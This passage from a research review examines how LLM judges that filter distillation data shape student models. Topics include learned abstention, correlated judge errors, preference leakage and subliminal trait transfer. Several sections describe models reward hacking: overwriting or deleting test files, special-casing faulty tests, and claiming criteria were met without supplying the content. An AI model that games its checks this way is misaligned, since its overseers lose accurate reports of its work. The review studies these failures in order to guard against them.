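Developers who monitored only accuracy and the abstention rate would have missed the lost category, because the strict judges changed which questions the students refused but barely changed the totals. Per 100 new questions, students of the strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew. Students whose grader rejected correct answers at random refused 26.6, and they abstained equally often overall.

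A second category disappeared in the same way. Students of the strict judges refused 83% of new "In what country is X?" questions whose answers Llama had known with near certainty. Students of equally strict random graders refused 42%, and students of the answer key refused 3%.

The losses were less regular at the more lenient threshold. With two of the four judges, Llama refused an average of 38% and 42% of the questions about capitals of former states, but single runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With the other two judges, it refused only 3% and 7%. The country questions showed no loss beyond that caused by random rejections. Both lost categories come from the same collection of questions. The researchers looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on any category, so the study couldn't test whether a student would inherit such a pattern.

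Fixed grading programs can cause a related problem. On one set of questions, a program that compared the text of answers with short reference answers rejected 37–39% of the answers that a separate audit counted as right. These false rejections occurred on every kind of question, and the students learned to refuse in general. In four of six Qwen runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

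### Why a panel of judges doesn't help much

A vote among several judges removes errors that they make separately, but not ones they share. Yue and Vance tested a panel of five judges from different developers, again set to accept 35% of answers. The panel told right answers from wrong ones better than any single member did. But because its members doubted the same answers, it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, and its students refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known.

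A more accurate panel could help indirectly, because it doesn't have to be as strict. The researchers loosened their panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middling threshold. It then rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, while the single judges rejected four to eight. The researchers did not train a student with the looser panel.

Statisticians can express how much a panel's errors overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

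effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, ten judges count as ten independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, so the ten count as about 3.5 independent judges. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ however large n is, so a thousand judges with that correlation would count as fewer than five.

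Stronger judges make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies helped little, because the errors of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

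A panel's effective number measures how much evidence its votes add to each other, and adding worse judges can raise it. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Some filters keep only examples on which every judge agrees, but judges can all make the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent judges, each right about 68% of the time, would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The whole panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely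 more than its best member's 71.8%.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority of 100 human labels as the truth, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But the judges' errors were just as dependent on a test of choosing between two answers, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

### From penalties to missing examples

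A judge's blind spot affects the student differently when the judge filters data than when it supplies a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a rejected answer less likely, while filtered fine-tuning only leaves it out of the training data, so nothing pushes the student away from "Rome". The effect depends on which answers the filter keeps instead.

Suppose the eight replies about the Roman Empire are candidates for a training set. If the filter drops the seven correct ones and accepts "I don't know", the only example left for that question is a refusal. A student trained on many such questions would probably learn much the same habit as Llama did. Best-of-n carries a similar risk because it always keeps one candidate, so it drops a correct answer whenever the judge scores another reply higher. If the filter instead keeps no replies about former states, the student gets no training on them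 and is more likely to go on answering as before.

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested false accepts and false rejects directly with fine-tuning. The student, Qwen3-4B, learned from its own solutions to programming problems, and hidden tests determined which were correct. When the researchers discarded three quarters of the correct solutions to every problem but kept the size of the training set fixed, the share of new problems the student solved changed by −0.03 points (95% interval −0.74 to 0.63).

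False accepts did matter. The researchers varied the share of correct solutions in a set of 1,300, using the same problems each time.

| Correct solutions in the set | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain shrank almost exactly in proportion to the share of wrong solutions. The mistakes didn't compound, which fits the idea that errors with little in common do harm mostly by taking up space in the training set that correct solutions could have filled.

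False rejects had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues compared a verifier that made only false rejects with one that made only false accepts, choosing the error rates so that φ − ψ was the same for both. The false rejects produced the larger training signal, and much of it pushed the model away from solutions that had passed. This supports the expectation that a filter's false rejects do less harm than the same errors in a reward. But the fine-tuning test dropped correct solutions evenly across problems, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge rejects every good answer of one kind.

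Other work suggests that supervised training, like reinforcement learning, is more sensitive to errors with a pattern than to random ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models that learned to add long numbers stayed accurate even when random answers replaced up to 80% of the correct ones in a late round of training. A model's own wrong answers did more damage than random ones when the data was about equally accurate. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that small models that had memorised random wrong answers to sums still used their general method of addition on new inputs.

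Where a mistake occurs within an example also matters. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites an earlier study in which language models tolerated many isolated errors, such as single miscalculations, but were sensitive to even a few that corrupted every later step.

For reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, similarly concludes that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), for example, a verifier that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the correct answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, probably because one-sided errors train the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

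### Exploits spread more easily than facts

Exploits are the false accepts most likely to become habits, because the same exploit works on many tasks. Deleting a failing test can make any bug look fixed, whereas a wrong answer about a country's capital is useful for only one question.

An early experiment of this kind, from 2024, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with expert iteration. The researchers wrote four sets of tasks with a flawed scoring rule that rewarded bad behaviour such as sycophancy. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five replies to each task and trained on the one that scored highest. Afterwards, it reward hacked 2.6 times as often as before on four sets of tasks it hadn't trained on.

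In one of the new tasks, the model chose between a sound program that failed a faulty test and a list of special cases written to pass every test. The rate of reward hacking rose by 19 percentage points in that task, but by only 1 point in a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own conduct. The model's private reasoning also referred more often to how someone would evaluate its reply. Thinking about the evaluation may be the habit that carried over, since it helps the model exploit any flawed scoring rule.

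The model is now obsolete, and the tasks were short multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt rewarded an exploit, whereas a real filter usually lets through only a few exploits. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied that more realistic case in *Countdown-Code*. Their task gives a model some numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once to reach a target. The model can also edit the file that tests its answer. OpenAI's o4-mini made about 16,000 attempts, and the filter kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

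Students fine-tuned on this data almost never cheated at first. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded any attempt that passed the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. The same model had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The fine-tuned model cheated the way its examples had shown, by overwriting the test, while a smaller model that discovered cheating without examples changed the target number.

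Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples but hardly ever cheated. For smaller models, the share of cheating examples affected how soon cheating began and often how common it became, even when the training set stayed the same size.

The habit also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Before any of this training, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests did so by copying expected values or returning fixed answers. After both stages, 38% did. The training data contained a different trick, overwriting a file, so the model seems to have learned something more general. The percentages are approximate because they come from a monitoring model whose agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

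When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the student solved more problems honestly than under any other remedy they tried. Removing the examples required an exact check of the arithmetic, and most tasks have no exact check. A filter's mistake can also escape notice. Testing the student trained with the cheating examples right after fine-tuning would have revealed almost no cheating, although the data had already prepared it to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning.

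### When the grader is related to the teacher

Developers usually learn whether a filter worked by grading the student, often with another language model as the judge. A judge related to the model that generated the training data tends to favour the student, so the grade can be too high. Li, Sun and colleagues call this bias preference leakage (*Preference Leakage*, 2025). It differs from self-preference because the judge is grading another model's work.

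"Preference Leakage" measured this bias by training one copy of a student on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, then having both models compare the two students. Suppose the GPT-4o judge gives the GPT-4o student 60% of the wins and the Gemini judge gives it 40%. The GPT-4o judge's figure is 20% above the 50% average. The preference leakage score averages this relative excess over the two students. The Gemini student's excess is also 20% here, so the score is 20%.

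The next table gives average scores on two benchmarks for the student model Mistral-7B. The last column converts each score into the share of wins a student would get from the related judge and from the unrelated judge if the two students were evenly matched on average.

| How the judge is related to the training data | Score | Related and unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote the answers | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
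| A model trained on its answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% | about 60% and 40% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| A model from another series by the same company wrote them | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |
| It only chose between two answers | 5.2% | 53% and 47% |

The first row averages 28.7% on one benchmark and 18.4% on the other. The effect isn't universal, because the scores were close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the judges. These scores also can't show which judge is right. On a separate set of answers with human labels, however, GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from students trained on its own output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred their opponents' answers.

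The preference seems to come partly from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would help little.

The last row of the table is the closest to filtering, because the judge selects answers but doesn't write them. Its lower score suggests that selection alone passes on less of a judge's taste. The comparison isn't exact, because the student in that row was trained with direct preference optimisation, which also teaches it to avoid the rejected answers. A pipeline in which the same model writes the trajectories, filters them and grades the student would belong in the first row.

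Using one model family to both filter and evaluate creates another problem, even if the judge isn't biased toward related models, because the grader can miss the same errors as the filter. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound calendar repairs, 10% of visible failures, and every repair that hides the error behind a confident closing message. Before training, 60% of a student's repairs are sound, 10% hide the error and 30% fail visibly. Afterwards, 50% are sound, 45% hide the error and 5% fail visibly. The judge's pass rate rises from 67% to about 90%, while the share of sound repairs falls from 60% to 50%.

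*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a gap of this kind. One student was trained on answers that a teacher had written to satisfy a list of criteria, then trained further with reinforcement learning. It increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria without supplying the required content. A search for such phrases flagged 75% of its answers. When the researchers had the same judge model regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for these claims alone, the student's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second student, which had started with a different kind of training and rarely made such claims, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Under the original instructions, the two students had scored almost equally well.

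Choosing a judge from another company reduces preference leakage, but the frontier judges Hossain and colleagues compared shared many of their mistakes despite coming from different companies. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed program to grade their student models.

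## What a filter passes on even when its verdicts are right

Hacking can spread through false accepts, but even a judge that never made one would leave much of what the student learns unchecked. The judge checks one thing about a trajectory, such as whether the final code fixes the bug, while the student learns to predict every token the teacher wrote, including its abandoned plans and habits of phrasing. In a sound repair of the calendar bug, the teacher may spend a page considering whether to delete the failing test before it writes the fix. A judge that looks only at the fix is right to accept the attempt, but the student also learns to write the page about deleting the test.

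### Honest solutions that taught hacking

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a reward hacker from examples that contain no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but one test case listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. To pass every test, a program has to special-case that input and return the wrong answer on purpose.

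The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini generate solutions with a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model special-cased 28% of the time.

To remove the hacks, they then drew ten solutions for each problem, used a language model as judge to select honest ones, and discarded any problem that had only hacks. They checked the examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

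Finally, the researchers deleted the system prompt from the examples, leaving an ordinary request, some reasoning and an honest program in each, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased significantly more often than before training. A control model trained on the honest solutions with the original prompt kept special-cased less often than before training. The honest programs alone therefore can't explain the increase, which depended on removing the prompt.

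The prompt's influence was visible in the reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the 146 examples. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In the problem about three numbers, it wrote that it could add a condition to work around the faulty test, and then returned the true minimum.

A simple calculation shows how such examples could increase hacking. Let s be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about how to pass the tests, and h the share of those attempts that end in a hack. If hacks come only from this kind of reasoning, then

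hack rate = s × h

Suppose a model reasons about the tests 10% of the time and hacks in 50% of those cases, so its overall hack rate is 5%. Training on honest examples might make it hack in only 30% of those cases but reason about the tests 50% of the time, which would raise its overall hack rate to 15%. A model that already reasons about the tests 80% of the time has little room to do so more often. If it stays at 80% and training lowers its hacking in those cases from 50% to 30%, its overall hack rate drops from 40% to 24%.

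These numbers are invented, but they fit what happened when Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which both hacked often before this training. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

The calculation also suggests that the effect could be temporary. A student that matched its training data exactly would never hack, because none of the examples contain hacking. Hacking increases only while the student has learned the reasoning more thoroughly than the restraint that follows it, so more data or longer training might reverse the result.

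### What readers disputed

The researchers published the work on the forum LessWrong, where one reader suggested that the judge had let hacks through. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough to check much of it by hand, with extra attention to examples containing words like "test" or "incorrect". The effect had also appeared in an earlier version of the experiment, which needed no judge to identify the hacks because the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one.

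Another reader thought the result would be less surprising if most of the reasoning looked suspicious. Azarbal drew ten examples at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The researchers were not very surprised that removing the prompt pushes a model towards hacking, but they were surprised that this push outweighed a training set in which every solution was honest. Training on the programs without the reasoning would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable.

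The filter may also have changed which problems the student saw. If it removes problems that often lead to hacks, the remaining problems are ones where the model talks about hacking but has little opportunity to do it. Drawing ten solutions per problem makes this less likely, because even problems that often lead to hacks will usually yield an honest solution to keep.

In the post, training on honest examples with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt left in. This is less striking than it seems, because a model trained on hacks with the prompt in place can learn to hack only when told to. Training on hacks with the prompt removed produced the most hacking.

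Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this coding task and its multiple-choice version. They say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models reward hack today, and they think flawed rewards likely reinforced hacks during those models' training. They worry that any procedure that makes a model think more about hacking might make it hack more, no matter how well developers detect hacks.

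This result matters for filtering because developers sometimes use a special prompt to get better work from a teacher, then remove it so that the student learns to work that way without the prompt. The student can also learn side effects of the prompt that the filter did not check for. The direction of the change matters. *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming*, a follow-up, describes the opposite swap, in which the prompt is more permissive during training than during generation. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and writing code only to pass the tests.

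### Traits that leave no visible trace

A careful reader could have found the talk of special-casing in those 146 examples. But in subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that never mentions the trait and seems unrelated to it.

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher told in its system prompt that it loved owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any output that referred to the trait. A student trained on the remaining numbers named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before training. Teachers fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with negative associations.

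Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary language, using a stricter filter than a realistic training pipeline would. GPT-4.1 nano served as both teacher and student. They told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A judge scored how well each paraphrase preserved the original meaning, and the filter kept only those scoring above 0.95 out of 1. The filter also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal.

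In a second version, the sentences insulted the animal the teacher loved, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table compares each student with one trained on paraphrases by a teacher without the prompt. It gives the difference, in percentage points, in how often the two students named the animal as their favourite.

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
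|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

The judge's verdicts seem to have been sound. When a second judge rescored samples of the accepted dolphin and eagle paraphrases, it rejected about 2% of them. The researchers also checked accepted paraphrases of the insulting sentences and found a softened or reversed meaning in at most 0.3%. A stricter judge of faithfulness would therefore have removed little, though no people rated the paraphrases systematically, so subtle differences in meaning may remain.

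The effect was strong for only two of the five animals. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) likewise found that the effect is real but its size depends on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, didn't show it at all.

### Why the teacher and student usually have to match

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts those activations in roughly one fixed direction, which the researchers call a steering vector. This shift makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes when it continues a number sequence.

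A filter can remove every mention of cats, but the slight changes that the teacher's preference for cats makes to its numbers remain. Training a copy of the same model to reproduce these numbers shifts its activations in the same direction as the teacher's, which makes it prefer cats too. Blank and colleagues tested this explanation on both the teacher and the student. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference but not all of it, so the explanation is incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge.

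It does explain why some traits fail to transfer. Adding steering vectors for four of the animals directly to Qwen2.5-7B had no effect on its preferences, and students didn't acquire a preference for any of the four from training data either.

It also explains why the effect rarely crosses from one model to another. Two models can both represent a love of cats, but the side effects on the numbers they write will differ. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own vectors for a set of traits, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits. Gisler and colleagues cite a study by Draganov and others in which a trait did pass between different models. The text in that study still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so a judge might have detected them.

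### A judge's taste among equally good answers

In these experiments, the teacher had the trait. A judge can have a trait too, and its choice of data may pass that trait on to the student even if the judge wrote none of the data.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student, Qwen2.5-7B, write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model acted as the judge, with a system prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. It scored each sequence c by how much this prompt raised the sequence's probability:

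score = log p(c | prompt about the animal) − log p(c | neutral prompt)

The student then trained on the highest-scoring sequence for each prompt. This best-of-5 selection can shift the data for each prompt by at most 0.81 nats. All the candidates were valid sequences, so no choice was a mistake by any ordinary standard of quality.

| Judge's animal | Training on the chosen sequences | Training on chosen and rejected sequences |
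|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | +5.47 |
| Lion | +1.98 | +9.51 |
| Panda | +1.04 | +0.29 |

The table gives the change in the student's preference for the animal, in points, relative to a student whose judge had only the neutral prompt. The first results column shows the effects of filtering, which are small. The second shows the effects of direct preference optimisation, where the preference grew much more for cats and lions but not for pandas.

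The scoring formula favours transfer because subtracting the neutral score leaves little except the trait. Most judges in current recipes give a verdict in words instead. When Magistrali and colleagues asked judges to name the sequence they preferred, the effect became weak and inconsistent, and with some judges the student moved in the wrong direction. The experiment shows that selection can carry a trait, but gives little reason to think that ordinary written verdicts carry it strongly. Blank and colleagues mention a more deliberate example by Aden-Ali and others, who developed a method for picking a subset of existing data that gives a student a bias absent from the full set.

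In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect without subtracting a neutral score. Their 1-to-2-billion-parameter students wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored each attempt by the probability it assigned to the text. They compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal, and detected transfer in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals.

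The largest of these effects changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 18%, and most changed it by less than 10%. They hardly ever changed which animal the students named when asked. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi gave both students the average of the two judges' scores instead, and the effect disappeared.

This was reinforcement learning, but best-of-n filtering could in principle carry the same signal. It uses only the ranking, and replacing the scores with simple ranks made no detectable difference in the two combinations where the researchers tried it.

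Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families, or in 16 tests with larger judges. These judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but the judges favoured different texts, and those texts didn't move the student in the same direction. Kim and Choi also tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some of these judges changed how the student described itself, but they shifted its implied choices by at most one percentage point.

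### Is it an artefact of one training method?

Many of the experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a model's original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices. Their rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets the correction's strength. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect also disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. Blank and colleagues found the same with full fine-tuning in three open models.

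The system prompt also mattered. The student that named the wolf 50% of the time did so only with the system prompt used in its training. Without a system prompt, it named the wolf 13% of the time. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable way of passing on traits.

That is good evidence against a general law that students inherit whatever their teachers prefer. It is weaker evidence that developers can ignore the effect, because many of them use LoRA, and a product that always runs with the system prompt it was trained with would meet the second condition. When Nief and colleagues used another prompt in both training and testing, their student named the wolf 98% of the time. Also, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the LoRA explanation covers Cloud and colleagues' strongest and most consistent results, because those came from OpenAI's fine-tuning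 service, and the company doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

### Filtering by influence instead of content

If the content of an example doesn't reveal a trait, its effect on the student might. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. One version, the influence function, scores a piece of training data z as

influence(z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

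Here L is the training loss and q is a set of test questions paired with answers that show the behaviour being measured, such as "dog" when asked for a favourite animal. The gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) describe how the model's parameters must change to make z or q more likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the loss is to different parameters. The score is high if learning z also pushes the model towards the behaviour in q.

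*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with three animals each. Data attribution worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs. Training on the highest-scoring 30% of number sequences was enough to produce the full effect, and a student trained only on the low-scoring ones named dogs less often than the untrained model did. The separation was much weaker for the same model and elephants.

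The best attribution method did better when it scored single tokens instead of whole sequences. To measure this, the researchers trained one student on the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. The gap between the two students was 0.25 to 1.30 times the full effect of subliminal learning, depending on the model and animal. When the method scored whole sequences, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. The signal seems to be in a few tokens scattered across many examples, so a filter that can only keep or drop whole trajectories is poorly suited to removing it.

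Masking divergence tokens usually worked better still. These are the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Finding them requires comparing several such teachers, which developers wouldn't normally have. Attribution has a similar drawback, because someone has to suspect a trait before writing questions to test for it. The researchers also computed their scores with a model that already had the preference.

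Two other studies report more success. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes liminal training, a modified form of fine-tuning that reduces the transfer of traits while preserving much of what the student should learn. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance on the task. The paper also reports subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested, so the effect isn't confined to number sequences.

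### When to improve the judge and when to change the teacher

A better verdict can remove a fault only if the trajectory shows it. The talk of special-casing in Azarbal and colleagues' data was visible, so a judge that read the reasoning could have chosen, from the ten solutions to each problem, an honest one that never considered a hack. Azarbal predicted that if this halved the number of examples mentioning tests, the effect would shrink by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The smaller figure allows for some subliminal transfer in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data. Developers could also keep such examples and mask the suspect passages, as Slinko and colleagues did with harmful steps. (Penalising a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning carries risks of its own.)

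A stricter judge can't do this for the dolphin paraphrases, because nothing in any one of them is wrong. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. If it has one, the safest remedy is to regenerate the data with a teacher that doesn't, or at least with one from a different family than the student. A teacher from another family can still pass on habits that show in its text, but a judge might catch those.

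Rejection-sampling fine-tuning often uses an earlier copy of the student as the teacher, which creates the match between models that subliminal learning seems to need. The risk is small as long as the two are alike, because the teacher has few traits that the student lacks. It grows when developers give the teacher a special prompt or extra training before it generates the data.

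## What happens when judging and retraining are repeated

In many recipes, the student trained on accepted trajectories becomes the next teacher. The judge filters the new teacher's attempts, and another student trains on what remains. Each round selects from a pool that earlier rounds have changed, so even a slight preference in the judge can build up.

### An exploit that compounds

In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, the judge accepted 90% of good work, 10% of ordinary failures and every exploit, so one round raised the exploits' share from 2% to 5.6%. Suppose the judge never changes and each student produces the three kinds of attempt in the same proportions as its training data.

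| Rounds of filtering | Good | Bad in ordinary ways | Exploits | Share the judge would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 68.0% | 2.0% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 19.0% | 5.6% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 84.0% | almost none | 16.0% | 91.6% |
| 26 | 49.2% | almost none | 50.8% | 95.1% |

After k rounds, each kind's share is proportional to its original share times its acceptance rate to the power k. Ordinary failures soon disappear, leaving mostly good work, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, and exploits, which it always accepts. The ratio of exploits to good work therefore grows by a factor of 1.11 each round. The share of good work peaks after the third round, and exploits outnumber good work after about 26 rounds. The judge's pass rate keeps rising even after the share of good work starts to fall.

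If the judge accepted 90% of exploits instead of all of them, the share of exploits would settle at 6.25%. The long-run outcome depends on whether the judge accepts exploits at a higher rate than good work. A judge that rejects a lot of good work is therefore riskier in a loop than in a single round. If the judge accepted 70% of good attempts and still accepted every exploit, exploits would take over after eight rounds.

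### Drifting towards the verifier's beliefs

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a student that fits a general rule to its data and so, unlike a student that only copies, can produce examples its first teacher didn't. The rule is a linear regression, y = xᵀθ* + noise, where θ* is an unknown list of numbers. The student first estimates θ* from real data. In each round, it generates new examples from its current estimate, a verifier discards some, and the student re-estimates θ* from the rest.

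The verifier has its own belief about the answer, θ_c, and accepts an example if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The verifier accepts an example only if y is close enough to what it would have predicted. Its bias, Δ = ‖θ* − θ_c‖, is the distance between the truth θ* and the verifier's estimate θ_c. A smaller radius r makes it reject more examples, and σ_c allows for noise.

In the simplest case, the student estimates a single number. Suppose the true average of some quantity is 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the verifier accepts values between 8 and 14, a range centred on 11. A student whose first estimate is 9 generates values around 9. The verifier rejects more of them at the bottom than at the top, so the accepted values average about 10.0, which becomes the student's new estimate. With plenty of data in each round, the next estimates are 10.4, 10.7 and 10.8, and they continue to approach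 11. The first round removes nearly all of the student's error, but later rounds make the estimate too high, eventually by almost 1.

The first round also reduces variance. Two students that started at 9 and 11 because of luck in their real data would be only 1.0 apart after one round. But a student that started at 10 would move to about 10.5, so filtering would only hurt it.

Theorem 3.1 describes this trade-off for one round. For a single number, it says that the student's average squared error, divided by the variance of the noise, is approximately

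m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀

Here n₀ is the number of real examples and n₁ is the number of accepted synthetic ones. The constants m₁ and m₃ come from the verifier's bias and are zero if it has none, while m₂ lies between 0 and 1. The full theorem sums one such expression for each direction in the data. Without filtering, the estimate from real data has an error of 1/n₀. An unbiased verifier improves on this once n₁ is large, because m₂² is less than 1. A biased verifier adds m₁² to the error, and more synthetic data does not reduce this term.

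If n₁ is very large and the small term m₁m₃ is ignored, filtering helps only when m₁² is below (1 − m₂²)/n₀. Quadrupling the amount of real data therefore halves the limit on m₁, so a verifier that helps a weak student trained on little real data may harm a stronger one trained on more.

Theorem 4.1 covers many rounds:

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σⱼ ρ^(2(k − j) − 1)/nⱼ

The left side is the expected squared distance between the student's estimate after k rounds and the verifier's belief, θ_c. On the right, ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the influence of the starting point shrinks with each round. If ρ is 0.8, about 1% of the initial squared distance remains after ten rounds. The sum is sampling noise for p parameters, and it approaches zero if the number of accepted examples, nⱼ, keeps growing. The student then converges to θ_c, with an error equal to the verifier's bias.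 Selectivity affects only how fast the student converges.

This result holds only if the verifier rejects values that are too low as well as values that are too high. Yi and colleagues also show that if the verifier has a limit on only one side, the estimate never settles and eventually passes any bound. A judge that penalises short answers but never long ones might have a similar effect on length.

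### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the loop on handwritten digits, starting with an image generator trained on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new digits, and a verifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones kept the 10% it rated most realistic for each numeral. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The best student reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images degraded severely.

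The strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator, and filtering with it gave the students some of that extra information. With weaker verifiers, the students stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator was also trained on all 60,000 images at the start, filtering no longer improved its score, as Theorem 3.1 would suggest, but still prevented the collapse.

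Quality peaked by one measure but not by another. In separate runs of 50 rounds, the researchers tracked a loss that penalises the generator for giving real test images a low probability. This loss fell for 10 to 15 rounds and then rose, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The digits, however, kept getting sharper and cleaner. The verifier checked for realism but not variety, and it disproportionately rejected kinds of digit that were hard for the generator to draw.

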